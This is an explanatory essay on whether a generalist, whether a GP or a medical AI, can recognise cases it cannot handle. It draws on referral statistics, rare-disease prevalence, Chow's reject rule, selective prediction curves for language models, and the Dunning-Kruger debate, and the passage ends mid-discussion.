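# Whether a generalist that handles ninety percent of common conditions can recognise the cases it cannot handle

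## What does it mean to recognise a case one cannot handle?

In most health systems, patients see a generalist first. This is usually a general practitioner (GP), a doctor who takes cases of every kind, handles most of them and refers the rest to a specialist or a hospital. A nurse following a protocol can do the same job for a narrower range of cases, and so, in principle, can a medical AI system. A generalist needs skill with common conditions, but also needs to recognise the cases it cannot handle, because specialists mostly see referred patients.

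A GP might see a girl of twenty months who has had a fever since the night, is listless and has vomited twice. The GP has seen hundreds of such children, and nearly every child with these symptoms has a viral infection that will pass without treatment. But this girl has meningococcal disease, a bacterial infection of the blood or of the membranes around the brain. Most children with it have only vague symptoms for the first four to six hours, yet they can be close to death within a day. *Who spots the spots?* describes 126 children with the disease. Their parents had noticed fever in 122, lethargy in 112 and vomiting in 96, but neck stiffness, the textbook sign, in only 14. In the two days before they entered hospital, 60 of the children had seen a doctor who did not admit them, and for 50 of the 60 that doctor was a GP.

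The GP needs to see that this girl may differ from the hundreds of children before her, and to call an ambulance. The GP cannot treat her in the surgery, but doesn't need to, and doesn't need to name the disease yet. The question is whether a GP who was right about the hundreds can be relied on to see that this child may be different.

An *out-of-scope case* is one that a given generalist would get wrong if working alone, for whatever reason. Every other case is *in scope*. A *handover* is when the generalist passes a case to someone more able, whether doctors call it referral, escalation or deferral. Scope depends on the generalist, so a child whose condition is beyond a GP can be a routine case for a paediatric intensive care unit. Because the definition depends on how the case would have ended, nobody can tell whether a case is out of scope just by looking at the patient on arrival.

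### Ninety percent of what?

A generalist could handle ninety percent in very different senses: ninety percent of consultations, ninety percent of the conditions in textbooks, or the conditions that cause ninety percent of the harm.

The best figures on consultations come from BEACH, an Australian survey in which about 1,000 GPs a year each recorded 100 successive consultations. *Common general practice presentations* (Cooke, Valenti and colleagues, 2013) ranks by frequency the 305,738 problems that GPs managed in 194,100 of these consultations. A few problems are much more common than the rest, with high blood pressure alone making up 5.7%, and after those the frequencies fall slowly.

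| Share of all problems managed | Different problems needed to reach it |
|---|---|
| 10% | 3 |
| 25% | 9 |
| 50% | 34 |
| 75% | 102 |
| 85% | 167 |

At least one of the 167 most common problems came up in 90% of consultations, but patients often bring more than one problem. Only 78% of consultations involved nothing outside the 167. Another 12% involved both a common problem and a rarer one, and 10% involved only rarer problems. A generalist who knew only the 167 would therefore meet something unfamiliar in 22% of consultations, rather than 10%. That is about 32 consultations a week for a GP with the weekly workload of 144 that Cooke and colleagues assume.

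Counted by condition, the same generalist looks almost ignorant. Cooke and colleagues put the number of described conditions at more than 11,000, and 167 is about 1.5% of that. (The comparison is rough, since the survey counts check-ups and repeat prescriptions as problems and lumps some diseases together.)

The harm from misdiagnosis is distributed differently again. *Burden of serious harms from diagnostic error in the USA* (Newman-Toker, Nassery and colleagues, 2023) estimates that misdiagnosis of dangerous diseases kills or permanently disables 795,000 Americans a year. Fifteen diseases account for 50.7% of this harm, and five of them (stroke, sepsis, pneumonia, clots in the veins and lung cancer) account for 38.7%. Stroke is 168th in the Australian ranking, so a generalist could master the 167 most common problems without learning to recognise it.

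Those American figures cover hospitals as well as GPs' surgeries, so they do not apply directly to general practice. Malpractice claims in primary care may be spread across more diseases: according to *Missed diagnostic opportunities and English general practice*, no single disease makes up more than 5% of them. But the diseases that recur in these claims are again not the ones GPs see most often. MDDUS's *Missed or delayed diagnoses most common in malpractice claims* (2013), a notice from a British organisation that defends doctors, summarises a review of 34 studies and names cancer and heart attack in adults and meningitis in children.

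Referral statistics give another figure near ninety percent. In his foreword to *General practice activity in Australia 2014–15* (Britt, Miller and colleagues, 2015), Max Kamien, an emeritus professor of general practice, writes that GPs refer one problem in sixteen to a specialist and manage the other 94% themselves. *General practice activity in Australia 2015–16* (Britt, Miller and colleagues, 2016) reports 6 specialist referrals per 100 problems, or 10 per 100 consultations, because the average consultation dealt with about one and a half problems. *Improving the management of musculoskeletal conditions* gives 5% of consultations as typical for England, and *Irish GP referral rates and influencing factors* gives an average of 11.7%, with individual GPs ranging from 1% to 26%.

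These figures measure *coverage*, the share of all cases that a generalist keeps and settles itself, but not whether it settled them correctly. The Irish GP's 1% referral rate could mean that the GP is very able, has an easy set of patients, or fails to refer people who need it. A GP can also settle a case without knowing what was wrong. Doctors call someone who arrives with symptoms and no diagnosis an *undifferentiated patient*, and some patients also leave without a diagnosis. In the 2015–16 survey, 19.3% of problems stayed on the record as a symptom or complaint.

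### Conditions that are rare singly and common together

The conditions a generalist cannot handle matter even if each is rare, because together they can affect many people. If 2,000 conditions each affect one person in 50,000, and few people have two of them, then together they affect about 4% of the population.

Real estimates are close to that. Orphanet, a European database, lists 6,172 rare diseases, and Nguengang Wakap, Lambert and colleagues (2019) found in *Estimating cumulative point prevalence of rare diseases* that 84.5% of those they could analyse affect fewer than one person in a million. Yet rare diseases as a group affect 3.5 to 5.9% of people, according to an estimate cited in *Unveiling the epidemiological landscape of rare diseases* (Yamazaki, Lucano and colleagues, 2024). *The estimated burden of rare diseases in South Africa using Orphanet* gives a figure of 4.8% for that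 country.

The burden is uneven within the group too. Nguengang Wakap and colleagues attribute about 80% of it to 149 diseases, and in the South African estimate the 3,135 rarest diseases account for less than 1% of patients. Teaching a generalist a few hundred more diseases could therefore shrink the problem considerably. Thousands of others would still turn up occasionally, but each too rarely for the generalist to become familiar with it through practice.

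It is less clear how many of these patients a GP knowingly meets. In *General Practice Care for Patients with Rare Diseases in Belgium*, 111 practices reported a median of one active rare-disease patient each. At a prevalence of 3.5%, a list of 1,000 people should contain 35. Part of the gap must come from undercounting, since 14 practices said they might have missed some patients, and part may well be patients whose disease nobody has diagnosed yet.

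### Four ways for a case to fall out of scope

Rarity is only one source of difficulty. *Diagnostic difficulty and error in primary care* (2008), a systematic review, covers research on misdiagnosis of cancers, heart attack, meningitis and HIV, but also of iron deficiency anaemia and asthma. Asthma ranks 14th among the problems that Australian GPs manage. The recurring features of difficult cases are very low prevalence, untypical or vague presentation, other illnesses in the same patient, and signs that are easy to overlook. Sorting such cases into four kinds helps with handover.

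A case may involve a rare condition that the generalist knows little or nothing about. Experience cannot fill the gap, because the generalist so rarely sees such conditions. *Meningococcemia in an 11 Months Old Infant*, a case report, notes that clinicians see very few patients with meningococcal disease in a career. Ann Van den Bruel, a primary care researcher, points out in a University of Oxford statement that immunisation has made serious childhood infections rarer and left doctors with less practice at spotting them.

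A case may also involve a common condition with unusual signs, such as a heart attack without chest pain. *Atypical Presentations at Risk for Diagnostic Errors in Internal Medicine* describes an atypical presentation as, among other things, a shortage of the features doctors most often see in patients with the disease. Here the generalist knows the condition but does not recognise it in the patient.

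Another kind of case is a dangerous condition that looks like a harmless one, as the girl's did. The King's Fund (2010), a British health think tank, lists the overlap in symptoms between serious and common conditions among the reasons diagnosis in general practice is hard. *The Kent meningococcal outbreak 2026* warns that people may mistake early meningococcal disease for influenza or, among students, for a hangover. This kind is probably the worst for a generalist who relies on a sense that something does not fit, because the common explanation accounts for all the symptoms even though it is false.

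Finally, the doctor may lack decisive information. Van den Bruel says that when a child has been ill for only a few hours, the body has not yet developed the specific signs. No specialist could do better from the same facts, and the hospital is "more able" mainly because it can watch the child and run tests. At other times the signs exist but are out of sight. On darker skin, a meningococcal rash may show only on the palms, the soles, the roof of the mouth or the inner eyelids, none of which a doctor can see over the telephone.

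The kinds overlap, and the girl belongs to three of them at once. Her case also shows that a rare disease is not always difficult to recognise. Once a child with this infection has a spreading purple rash and falling blood pressure, hardly any clinician would hesitate, though the disease is still rare. Doctors also miss common conditions, some much more often than others. Heart attack and stroke are about equally common in the United States, at roughly a million a year each, but doctors miss about 1.5% of heart attacks and 17.5% of strokes, according to Newman-Toker in *Burden of harm from diagnostic error still high*. A generalist that decided which cases to hand over by how rare they were would hand over some easy cases and keep many strokes that are hard to recognise.

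### Solving, noticing and acting

Three things can go wrong before the girl gets into an ambulance. The GP may be unable to solve the case, which is not a failing in itself, since every generalist has limits. The GP may also not notice that the case is beyond them. Or the GP may notice that something is wrong and still send her home, perhaps because the examination was reassuring or the last five worries proved unfounded.

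A Flemish study lets us distinguish the last two. In *Clinicians’ gut feeling about serious infections in children*, Van den Bruel, Thompson and colleagues (2012) studied 3,890 children who came to primary care and asked whether the doctor had an intuition that something was wrong, even without knowing why. On clinical assessment the doctors judged 3,369 of the children not severely ill, but six of these later entered hospital with a serious infection. Pulse, a British magazine for GPs, reported that acting on gut feeling would have caught two of the six and raised 44 false alarms. In those two cases the doctor had noticed something that could have changed the outcome, but in the other four there was no gut feeling to act on. Six children are too few to show how common each failure is, but both occur, and they call for different remedies. Better knowledge of warning signs might have helped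 with the four, while in the other two cases the doctor needed a reason, or permission, to trust the unease.

These figures illustrate the two basic measures of recognition. *Sensitivity* is the share of out-of-scope cases that the generalist hands over. If the doctors had referred every child in this group about whom they felt uneasy, sensitivity would have been two out of six, or 33%. The *false handover rate* is the share of in-scope cases that the generalist hands over, which would have been 44 out of 3,363, or 1.3%. Statisticians more often report specificity, which is 100% minus the false handover rate, here 98.7%.

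Sensitivity means little without the false handover rate, and vice versa. A GP who sent every child to hospital would have a sensitivity of 100%, and one who sent none would have a false handover rate of zero. Van den Bruel and Thompson describe a rule for serious infection that flags a child who has any of four features: the doctor's gut feeling that something is wrong, breathlessness, a temperature above 39.5°C, or diarrhoea if the child is aged 12 to 30 months. Its sensitivity is 97% and its specificity 87%, so it flags 13% of the children who have no serious infection. These results can't be compared directly with the Flemish figures for gut feeling alone, which cover only children whom a doctor had already judged not severely ill. A high false handover rate also doesn't guarantee that dangerous cases are recognised in time. *The "Petechiae in children" (PiC) study* reports that hospital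 doctors admit large numbers of feverish children with a rash who turn out not to have meningococcal disease, yet some who do have it are still diagnosed late.

The false handover rate is easily confused with the share of handovers that were needless. *Improving the management of musculoskeletal conditions* mentions reports that up to 30 or 40% of English referrals may be inappropriate or avoidable, but notes that there is no reliable definition of "appropriate". Even if 40% of referrals are needless, a 5% referral rate means two needless referrals per 100 consultations.

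*Calibration* is a separate property, the agreement between stated confidence and the frequency of being right. A doctor who says "I am ninety percent sure" on a hundred occasions and is right on ninety of them is well calibrated at that level. Calibration is useful, but a GP who is right about 90% of all patients and declares ninety percent confidence in every one is perfectly calibrated and still has no help in deciding whom to refer. To recognise the cases they cannot handle, the GP has to be less confident about the patients they are more likely to get wrong.

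### A thousand patients

An example shows how these quantities trade off. A generalist receives 1,000 patients, one after another. If it handled them all alone, it would get 900 right (the in-scope cases) and 100 wrong (the out-of-scope cases). This split is assumed. It resembles the Australian finding that one in ten consultations involves only less common problems, but how common a problem is differs from whether a GP can handle it. GPs handle many less common problems correctly and get some common ones wrong.

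The 100 arrive unmarked among the 900. Some have diseases the generalist has never heard of, and some, like the girl, seem to have a cold. The generalist may hand over any patient, and each choice changes its coverage and its *selective risk*, the error rate among the cases it keeps. The harm a missed case does helps determine how many of the 100 it must catch and how many of the 900 it can hand over with them.

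## How good must the recognition be?

Let *p* be the out-of-scope share of the 1,000 patients, *s* the sensitivity and *f* the false handover rate. The generalist then misses a share *p*(1 − *s*) of all patients and hands over a share *ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*. In the example *p* is 0.1. With a sensitivity of 90% and a false handover rate of 10%, the generalist hands over 90 of the 100 out-of-scope patients and misses 10. It also hands over 90 of the 900 patients it would have got right, so half of its 180 handovers are unnecessary.

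| Generalist | *s* | *f* | Missed | Handed over | Needlessly | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps everyone | 0% | 0% | 100 | 0 | 0 | 10% |
| Picks at random | 18% | 18% | 82 | 180 | 162 | 10% |
| Reluctant | 50% | 2% | 50 | 68 | 18 | 5.4% |
| Moderate | 90% | 10% | 10 | 180 | 90 | 1.2% |
| Cautious | 99% | 30% | 1 | 369 | 270 | 0.2% |

Needless handovers are common because in-scope patients outnumber the others nine to one, and the imbalance grows as the generalist learns to handle more conditions. If only 10 patients in 1,000 were out of scope, the moderate generalist would catch nine, miss one and hand over 99 needlessly. It would miss a tenth as many out-of-scope patients as before, but specialists would still receive 108 patients, down from 180, and 92% of them would not need a specialist.

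The same thing happens with Van den Bruel and Thompson's four-feature rule for serious infection (sensitivity 97%, specificity 87%). If 5 in every 1,000 children brought to a GP had a serious infection (an assumed figure), the rule would flag about 134 children to catch nearly all of the five.

### What ninety percent accuracy leaves open

Every generalist in the table would get 900 of the 1,000 patients right if it worked alone. That accuracy fixes *p* at 10%, but *s* can still be anything from zero to 100%. The generalist that picks at random sends specialists as many patients as the moderate one does, but catches 18 out-of-scope cases while the moderate one catches 90. The random generalist's selective risk stays at 10% because it refers the same fraction of in-scope and out-of-scope patients.

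Real systems with similar accuracy can differ this much too. Albzour and Lam (2026), in *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification*, compared a single image classifier with the average of two classifiers at sorting cervical cells into normal and abnormal. Accuracy did not differ significantly, but when they ranked the answers from most to least confident, the single classifier's first error came after the top 18.3% of answers, and the averaged classifier's came after the top 72.8%. The dataset has just 917 images, and one confident mistake ends an error-free run, so another dataset could give quite different figures. The averaged classifier was slightly worse calibrated, although it was much better at ranking its errors last.

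Folding handovers into a single accuracy score doesn't help either. As *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) points out, an abstention is neither correct nor incorrect, so any single score has to give it an arbitrary value. The choice of value can reverse the ranking of two generalists who see the same patients. The reluctant generalist scores 88% and the moderate one 81% if handovers count as wrong answers, but 95% and 99% if handovers aren't counted.

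### Chow's rule

Choosing between these generalists requires judging how bad a missed case is compared with a handover. The standard way to do this comes from work on machines that read printed characters, which can either guess at a smudged letter or reject it and leave it to a person. *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions* (Chow, 1957) minimises expected loss, with separate weights for errors, rejections and correct readings.

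The derivation is short. Let *e* be the chance that the generalist gets this particular patient wrong. An error costs *E* and a handover costs *H*, whoever the patient is. Keeping the patient has an expected cost of *e* × *E*, and handing the patient over costs *H*. Handover is therefore cheaper whenever

*e* > *H* / *E*.

The total expected cost is the sum over all patients, so choosing the option with the lower expected cost for each patient also minimises the total. If handling a case correctly has a cost *C*, it must be subtracted from both *H* and *E*. In *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018), the threshold therefore depends on the ratio (*H* − *C*) / (*E* − *C*). The simple version also assumes that specialists never err. If they do, *e* should be the generalist's chance of error minus the specialist's.

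Now suppose each handover carries a loss of 1 and each error a loss of 50. A GP should then refer any patient for whom the chance of error is above 1/50, or 2%, so a GP who is 97% sure should still refer. Of every 100 such referrals, 97 are needless, but the total loss is 100, compared with 150 from the three errors expected if the GP kept all 100 patients.

At these prices, a generalist that is right 90% of the time but cannot tell which patients it is likely to get wrong should refer them all to a specialist, because each has a 10% chance of error, five times the threshold. Referring all 1,000 patients costs 1,000, while keeping them all costs 5,000. The total is 419 for the cautious generalist, 680 for the moderate one and 2,568 for the reluctant one. The reluctant generalist is therefore worse than having no generalist and sending everyone straight to a specialist, assuming there were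 enough specialists.

Keeping patients is better than handing everyone over only if the selective risk is below *H* / *E*, which is 2% here. A generalist with a false handover rate of 2% therefore needs a sensitivity of at least 82%.

The figure of 50 is invented, and the ranking depends on it. If an error is less than about 2.8 times as bad as a handover, the reluctant generalist ranks best of the three. Between 2.8 and 21 times, the moderate one ranks best, and above 21, the cautious one does. People who disagree about how readily a GP should refer may agree about the GP's abilities and differ only about how bad an error is compared with a handover.

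Errors also differ in how much harm they do. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) states a more general form of Chow's rule that allows for this, which is to reject a case when the expected loss from answering is at least the loss from rejecting. Suppose a GP has a 10% chance of misnaming a harmless rash, and the mistake does as much harm as two handovers. The expected loss is 0.2 handovers, so the GP should keep the patient. If another patient has a 0.5% chance of an error as harmful as 1,000 handovers, the expected loss is 5 handovers and the GP should hand the patient over. A threshold of 2% is therefore probably far too high for the girl with meningococcal disease. If missing her illness is as harmful as 1,000 handovers, the threshold would be 0.1%, and a GP who followed it could properly refer 999 children who did not need it for every one who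 did.

### When specialists are scarce

So far, the generalist could hand over every patient it wanted to. Now suppose that it can sort its 1,000 patients into three groups by how likely it is to make an error on them, and that its estimates are correct.

| Group | Patients | Chance of error | Out-of-scope patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 700 | 1% | 7 |
| Doubtful | 200 | 9% | 18 |
| Alarming | 100 | 75% | 75 |

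With a threshold of 2%, the generalist hands over all 300 patients in the doubtful and alarming groups and misses seven others who needed handing over. Of the 200 doubtful patients, 182 did not need handing over, but keeping the group would have cost 900 in errors, compared with 200 for handing it over.

If the specialist has room for only 100 patients, the best the generalist can do is send the alarming group, which means missing 25 patients. Chow also covered this problem of minimising errors for a given rejection rate. The generalist behaves as though the penalty for a handover were at least 4.5 instead of 1, since 4.5 is the level at which keeping a doubtful patient becomes worthwhile.

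This generalist's measured sensitivity would be 75%. With more specialists available, it would be 93%, even though the generalist would be no better at telling patients apart. The generalist had doubts about 18 of the 25 patients it missed, but kept them because the specialists had no room, so teaching it to notice more would do little for those 18.

### The harm of needless handovers

Lowering the referral threshold after a missed case can lead to more needless referrals, which take up specialists' time and make other patients wait. Suppose specialists can see 150 patients for every 1,000 that reach the generalist. The moderate generalist refers 180, so the queue grows by 30 with each 1,000. If the generalist holds 144 consultations a week, a patient referred after sixteen months would wait about fourteen weeks. Only 90 of the 180 referred patients are out of scope, and the specialists could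 have seen all of them without a queue if the generalist had not referred the other 90.

Of 1,000 patients, the cautious generalist misses only one, but it refers 369, and the queue grows by 219. The patients it correctly recognised may then come to harm while they wait. An emergency such as the girl's can bypass the queue. For less obvious cases, a specialist can read the referral letters and bring some patients forward, but the specialist must then separate the dangerous cases from the harmless ones again, using only the letters.

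Needless handovers can also harm the patients directly. If specialists give each of these patients a test that raises a false alarm in 5% of healthy people (again an assumed figure), the moderate generalist's needless handovers lead to four or five false alarms, and the cautious one's to thirteen or fourteen. Some of the people with false alarms will go on to have a biopsy or an operation. A child may have blood tests and spend a night in hospital.

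Chow's rule can account for all of this by including the harm in *H*, but *H* changes as clinics fill. One more referral does little harm while a clinic has empty slots, but once it is full, each referral delays everyone behind it. "If in doubt, refer" is therefore sound advice only when another referral would do little harm. A threshold that is right for a single GP could do harm if every GP in a region adopted it.

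### Selective prediction and the ideal curve

Machine learning researchers call this selective prediction, meaning that a model answers only the cases it is confident about. In *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010) formally defined coverage and selective risk and asked which combinations of the two are achievable.

A *risk-coverage curve* shows the selective risk at each level of coverage. The generalist starts by keeping every patient, then hands them over one at a time, beginning with those it is least confident about. With the three groups above, the risk is 10% at full coverage, 2.8% after the generalist hands over the alarming group and 1% after it also hands over the doubtful group. The first 100 handovers prevent 75 errors, the next 200 prevent 18, and the last 700 would prevent only seven.

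Chow's rule determines when the generalist should stop handing over more cases. In 1970 Chow found a simple relation between errors and rejections, and *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) uses it to show that the slope of a plot of errors against rejections equals the threshold. At a threshold of 2%, the generalist should stop when preventing one more error would take more than 50 further handovers.

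*Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) describes an alternative for when nobody can agree on costs, which is to fix the highest acceptable selective risk and maximise coverage within it. This can treat individual patients quite differently from Chow's rule. With a limit of 2%, the generalist in the example could keep all 700 clear patients and 100 of the doubtful ones, because 16 errors among 800 patients is exactly 2%. Each of those 100 patients has a 9% chance of error, so Chow's rule with a 2% limit would send them all to the specialist. The generalist can keep them here because the 700 safer patients bring the average down.

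A perfect selector would rank every case it would get right ahead of every case it would get wrong. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) gives the resulting curve. If the accuracy at full coverage is *a*, a perfect selector makes no errors up to a coverage of *a*, and at any higher coverage *c* its accuracy is *a*/*c*. With the 1,000 patients, it would make no errors until it kept more than 900. The moderate generalist keeps 820 and makes ten errors, while a perfect selector would make none. The reluctant one keeps 932 and makes 50, while a perfect selector would make 32.

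El-Yaniv and Wiener show how a generalist could guarantee that it makes no errors among the patients it keeps. It considers every rule that fits all the past cases it has learned from, and keeps a new patient only if all these rules give the same answer. If the true rule is among them, the generalist is never wrong about a patient it keeps, and no other strategy with the same guarantee can keep more patients. If the number of possible rules is finite, the share of patients it hands over shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of past cases.

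With infinitely many possible rules, the guarantee can become worthless. El-Yaniv and Wiener prove that, even for rules as simple as a straight line between two classes, some distributions of cases force a selector that must have zero risk to reject everything. They obtain useful coverage for certain more convenient distributions. A GP could face the same problem. The rule that every feverish, listless, vomiting toddler has a viral illness fits the hundreds the GP has seen. So does the same rule with an exception for a child exactly like the one being examined. A GP who had to allow for every such exception would have to refer almost all of these children. The proofs also assume that the same signs always go with the same answer, which is false in the first hours of meningococcal disease.

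### How far real selectors fall short

Language models that answer medical questions are a convenient test because researchers can rank the answers by confidence and count the errors. *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026) reports the resulting curves for Alibaba's language model Qwen. It measures confidence as the gap between the probabilities of the model's two most likely answers. The ideal column below follows from Rabanser and Papernot's formula.

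| Share of English questions answered | Error rate, Qwen | Error rate, perfect selector |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 43.9% | 43.9% |
| 80% | 38.6% | 29.9% |
| 60% | 30.8% | 6.5% |
| 40% | 21.7% | 0% |
| 20% | 9.8% | 0% |

Confidence helped identify the questions the model was likely to get right, since random selection would leave the error rate at 43.9% however many questions it answered. But the model still got about one in ten wrong among the fifth of questions it was surest about. Selecting by confidence helped less where the model was weaker. On the Arabic questions, answering only the surest fifth cut the error rate from 57.0% to 35.4% for Qwen and from 69.2% to 54.3% for Jais, a model built for Arabic. The two sets of questions are not translations of each other, so language may not be the reason.

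Rabanser and Papernot measure the shortfall as the area between the real curve and the ideal one, which is the average loss of accuracy over all levels of coverage. Gemma 3 4B, a small language model, lost 10.7 percentage points on multiple-choice exam questions from many subjects. A version three times the size lost 8.2. Both models date from 2025 and stronger ones now exist, so the exact figures matter less than the pattern. When they split the questions by how well people and language models agreed on the answers, the smaller model lost only 1.8 points on the easiest quarter, where good selection was least needed, but 31.6 on the noisiest.

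Part of that shortfall is unavoidable. The perfect selector in the formula is given the outcome of each case in advance, but a real selector has only the signs, which cannot separate two patients who show the same signs and have different diseases. Rabanser and Papernot count this as irreducible noise. They attribute the rest to the limits of the model, errors in ranking, small samples, imperfect training, and differences between the training data and the cases the model is later used on.

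They also find that better calibration closes little of the gap. Suppose a model assigns 99% confidence to answers that are right 90% of the time. Lowering its confidence figures to match its accuracy leaves the cases in almost the same order, so the model hands over almost the same ones. Averaging several separately trained models changes the order, and it improved selection in their experiments, as it did in Albzour and Lam's.

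### When the chance of error is itself uncertain

Chow's rule is optimal only if *e*, the chance of error for the current patient, is correct. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* says such probabilities cannot be known exactly in practice. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that when the estimates contain errors, separate thresholds for different classes can give a better trade-off than a single threshold. Its evidence comes from remote-sensing images, but a clinic could do something similar by setting a lower error threshold for feverish infants than for adults with back pain.

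The requirement is a little weaker than it sounds because, as *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) notes, the rule depends only on which side of the threshold a case falls. A GP who would refer at a 2% risk doesn't need to know whether the risk is 10% or 60%, but does need to tell 1% from 3%, and for a very dangerous disease perhaps 0.01% from 0.2%.

Experience is a poor guide to differences that small. Suppose a GP has seen 300 toddlers with fever, lethargy and vomiting, and all of them recovered. If the true risk of a dangerous infection were 1 in 10,000, the chance of such a record would be 97%. If the risk were 1 in 500, it would still be 55%. With a referral threshold of 0.1%, the GP should refer the next child if the higher risk is the true one but not if the lower one is, and 300 good outcomes barely help to tell which is true. For a well-studied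 disease, the GP can use a figure from published research. For many of the thousands of rarer conditions, which the GP has also seen least, there may be no such figure.

The problem can be harder for machines. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) separates two reasons for declining a case. *Ambiguity rejection* is for cases where the model cannot reliably tell the known answers apart, and *novelty rejection* is for cases unlike anything in the training data. According to the paper, many common models learn only to separate the classes they were shown, so they cannot detect novelty. For example, a model trained on viral infections, ear infections and pneumonia divides 100% among those three whatever the child has. If it puts 99% on a viral infection, the remaining 1% is split between the other two, and none of it is assigned to meningococcal disease.

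One remedy is to add a second model that measures how unusual a case is. That may work for a patient with strange signs, but the model would probably rate the girl's case as familiar.

Mistakes of this kind can invalidate the whole calculation. Suppose the generalist mistakes 20 of the out-of-scope patients in the alarming group for ordinary cases and puts them in the clear group, with a stated risk of 1%. That group now has 720 patients and 27 errors, a true error rate of 3.75%, which is high enough that Chow's rule would send all of them to the specialist. The generalist keeps them because its estimate is still 1%. Lowering the threshold would not help, because any threshold low enough to refer the 20 would also refer the other 700.

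## Does skill with common cases bring the ability to notice uncommon ones?

A GP who is very good with ordinary illness may still mistake a dangerous case for a clear one. Having seen hundreds of viral infections, the GP knows what they look like, which should help in noticing when a child has something else. But to recognise that "viral infection" is the wrong diagnosis, the GP may also need to know something about the right one, and can't learn that from seeing viral infections.

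### Judging an answer and producing one

The psychology paper *Unskilled and Unaware of It* (Kruger and Dunning, 1999) makes the best-known argument that people who lack a skill also fail to notice their mistakes. It argues that in many fields, judging an answer takes the same knowledge as producing one. In its example, a person who cannot write a grammatical sentence also cannot spot an ungrammatical one.

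They tested this on Cornell University students in four studies. In each, students took a test and estimated how they ranked among other students. In three, they also estimated how many answers they had got right. In the humour study, students rated 30 jokes, and their score was how closely they agreed with professional comedians. The table shows the results for the quarter of students who scored lowest.

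| Test | Students in study | Actual rank of lowest quarter | Where they ranked their own ability | Answers they thought were right | Answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humour | 65 | 12th percentile | 58th percentile | not asked | not applicable |
| Logic | 45 | 12th | 68th | 14.2 of 20 | 9.6 |
| Grammar | 84 | 10th | 67th | 12.9 of 20 | 9.2 |
| Card puzzles | 140 | 13th | 55th | 5.5 of 10 | 0.3 |

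Some weeks after the grammar test, Kruger and Dunning invited back the lowest-scoring and highest-scoring quarters of students and gave each student five other students' tests to mark. The marks the weaker students gave correlated less closely with the true scores, at 0.37 on average against 0.66 for the stronger students. The weaker students did not lower their opinion of their own answers after seeing better ones.

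The card puzzles provide the most direct evidence. Each puzzle shows four cards, such as A, 7, B and 4, and a rule, such as "if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an odd number on the other". The student must choose which cards to turn over to test the rule. The answer is A and 4, because an even number behind the A or a vowel behind the 4 would break it. A common mistake is to choose A and 7, although nothing behind the 7 could break the rule.

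Kruger and Dunning gave half of the students about ten minutes of training in this kind of reasoning, then asked everyone to say which of their own test answers were right. In the lowest quarter, the trained students judged 9.3 of their 10 answers correctly and the untrained ones 3.5. The trained students in this group lowered their estimate of their own score from 5.3 to 1.0, while the untrained ones raised theirs from 5.8 to 6.3.

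The training taught these students how to solve the puzzles, which made them aware of their mistakes. If medicine works the same way, GPs will notice a disease they would otherwise miss only if they learn about that disease, and there are thousands of rare diseases.

### What the critics dispute

Much of the pattern in the table could appear even if strong and weak students had equally little insight into their own ability. Suppose every student guesses that they are at the 60th percentile. The lowest quarter, who average about the 12th percentile, would overestimate themselves by 48 points, and the highest quarter, who average about the 88th, would underestimate themselves by 28. Something like this happened in the logic study, where the lowest quarter thought they had 14.2 answers right and the highest quarter thought they had 14.0, when the highest quarter actually had 16.9.

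The guess of 60 combines two effects. First, when self-estimates are only weakly related to real scores, people with extreme scores tend to give estimates nearer the middle, which statisticians call *regression to the mean*. McIntosh and Della Sala (2022) point out in *Overconfident defenders of the Dunning-Kruger effect* that this happens between any two imperfectly correlated measures, including height and weight. Second, most people rate themselves above average, so the estimates centre on a value that is too high. Some students also land in the lowest quarter because they were unlucky on the test, which makes an accurate view of their ability look like overconfidence.

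Kruger and Dunning anticipated part of this objection, arguing that regression alone would produce errors of similar size in the lowest and highest quarters, but the lowest quarter's errors were nearly four times as large. A general tendency to rate oneself above average could explain the difference, but neither that tendency nor regression explains why training changed the students' estimates.

Gignac and Zajenkowski (2020), in *The Dunning-Kruger effect is (mostly) a statistical artefact*, proposed a different test. If less able people judge themselves less accurately, their self-ratings should be more scattered around the trend, and the line relating ability to self-rating should bend. Gignac and Zajenkowski asked 929 members of the public to rate their own intelligence and gave them a standard test of pattern puzzles. They found no significant difference in scatter and an almost perfectly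 straight line.

That result may depend on how Gignac and Zajenkowski converted the self-ratings. People marked one of 25 boxes, which were then converted to IQ scores from 40 to 160 in steps of five. In *Comment on Gignac and Zajenkowski*, Hiller (2023) points out that someone who marked box 20 was given a self-rated IQ of 135, the 99th percentile. That person probably meant something like the 80th percentile, an IQ of about 112. The conversion would shrink overestimates among the less able and inflate them among the more able, which could hide the effect. Hiller concedes that he is guessing at what people meant by the boxes.

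In *A rational model of the Dunning–Kruger effect supports insensitivity to evidence in low performers* (2021), Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths repeated the grammar and logic studies online, with about 3,500 people in each analysis. They compared two models of how people estimate their scores. In both, a person starts with a prior belief about their ability and updates it after each question, with some chance of being mistaken about whether they got that question right. In one model that chance is the same for everybody, while in the other it falls as the person's score rises, as Kruger and Dunning's theory requires.

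The second model fitted significantly better in both studies. In the best fit for logic, someone who got every answer wrong had a 50% chance of misjudging an answer, the same as guessing, and someone who got every answer right had a 35% chance. For grammar, the chances were 45% and 35%. These differences are modest, and the errors that Jansen and colleagues report imply that letting the chance vary reduced the model's squared error by only 1.0% for grammar and 1.6% for logic. McIntosh and Della Sala conclude that nearly all of the classic pattern is statistical. Jansen and colleagues also inferred these chances from total scores and did not ask people about individual answers.

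McIntosh, Moore and colleagues (2022), in *Skill and self-knowledge*, gave 151 students and graduates 90 pattern puzzles with two possible solutions each, and asked them to rate their confidence from 1 to 4 after every puzzle. They used the choices to calculate *d*′, a standard measure of how well a person tells right solutions from wrong ones. They used the ratings to calculate meta-*d*′, the *d*′ that would produce those ratings if the person had perfect insight into the evidence behind their choices. The ratio meta-*d*′/*d*′ shows how much of their knowledge people use when they judge their own answers.

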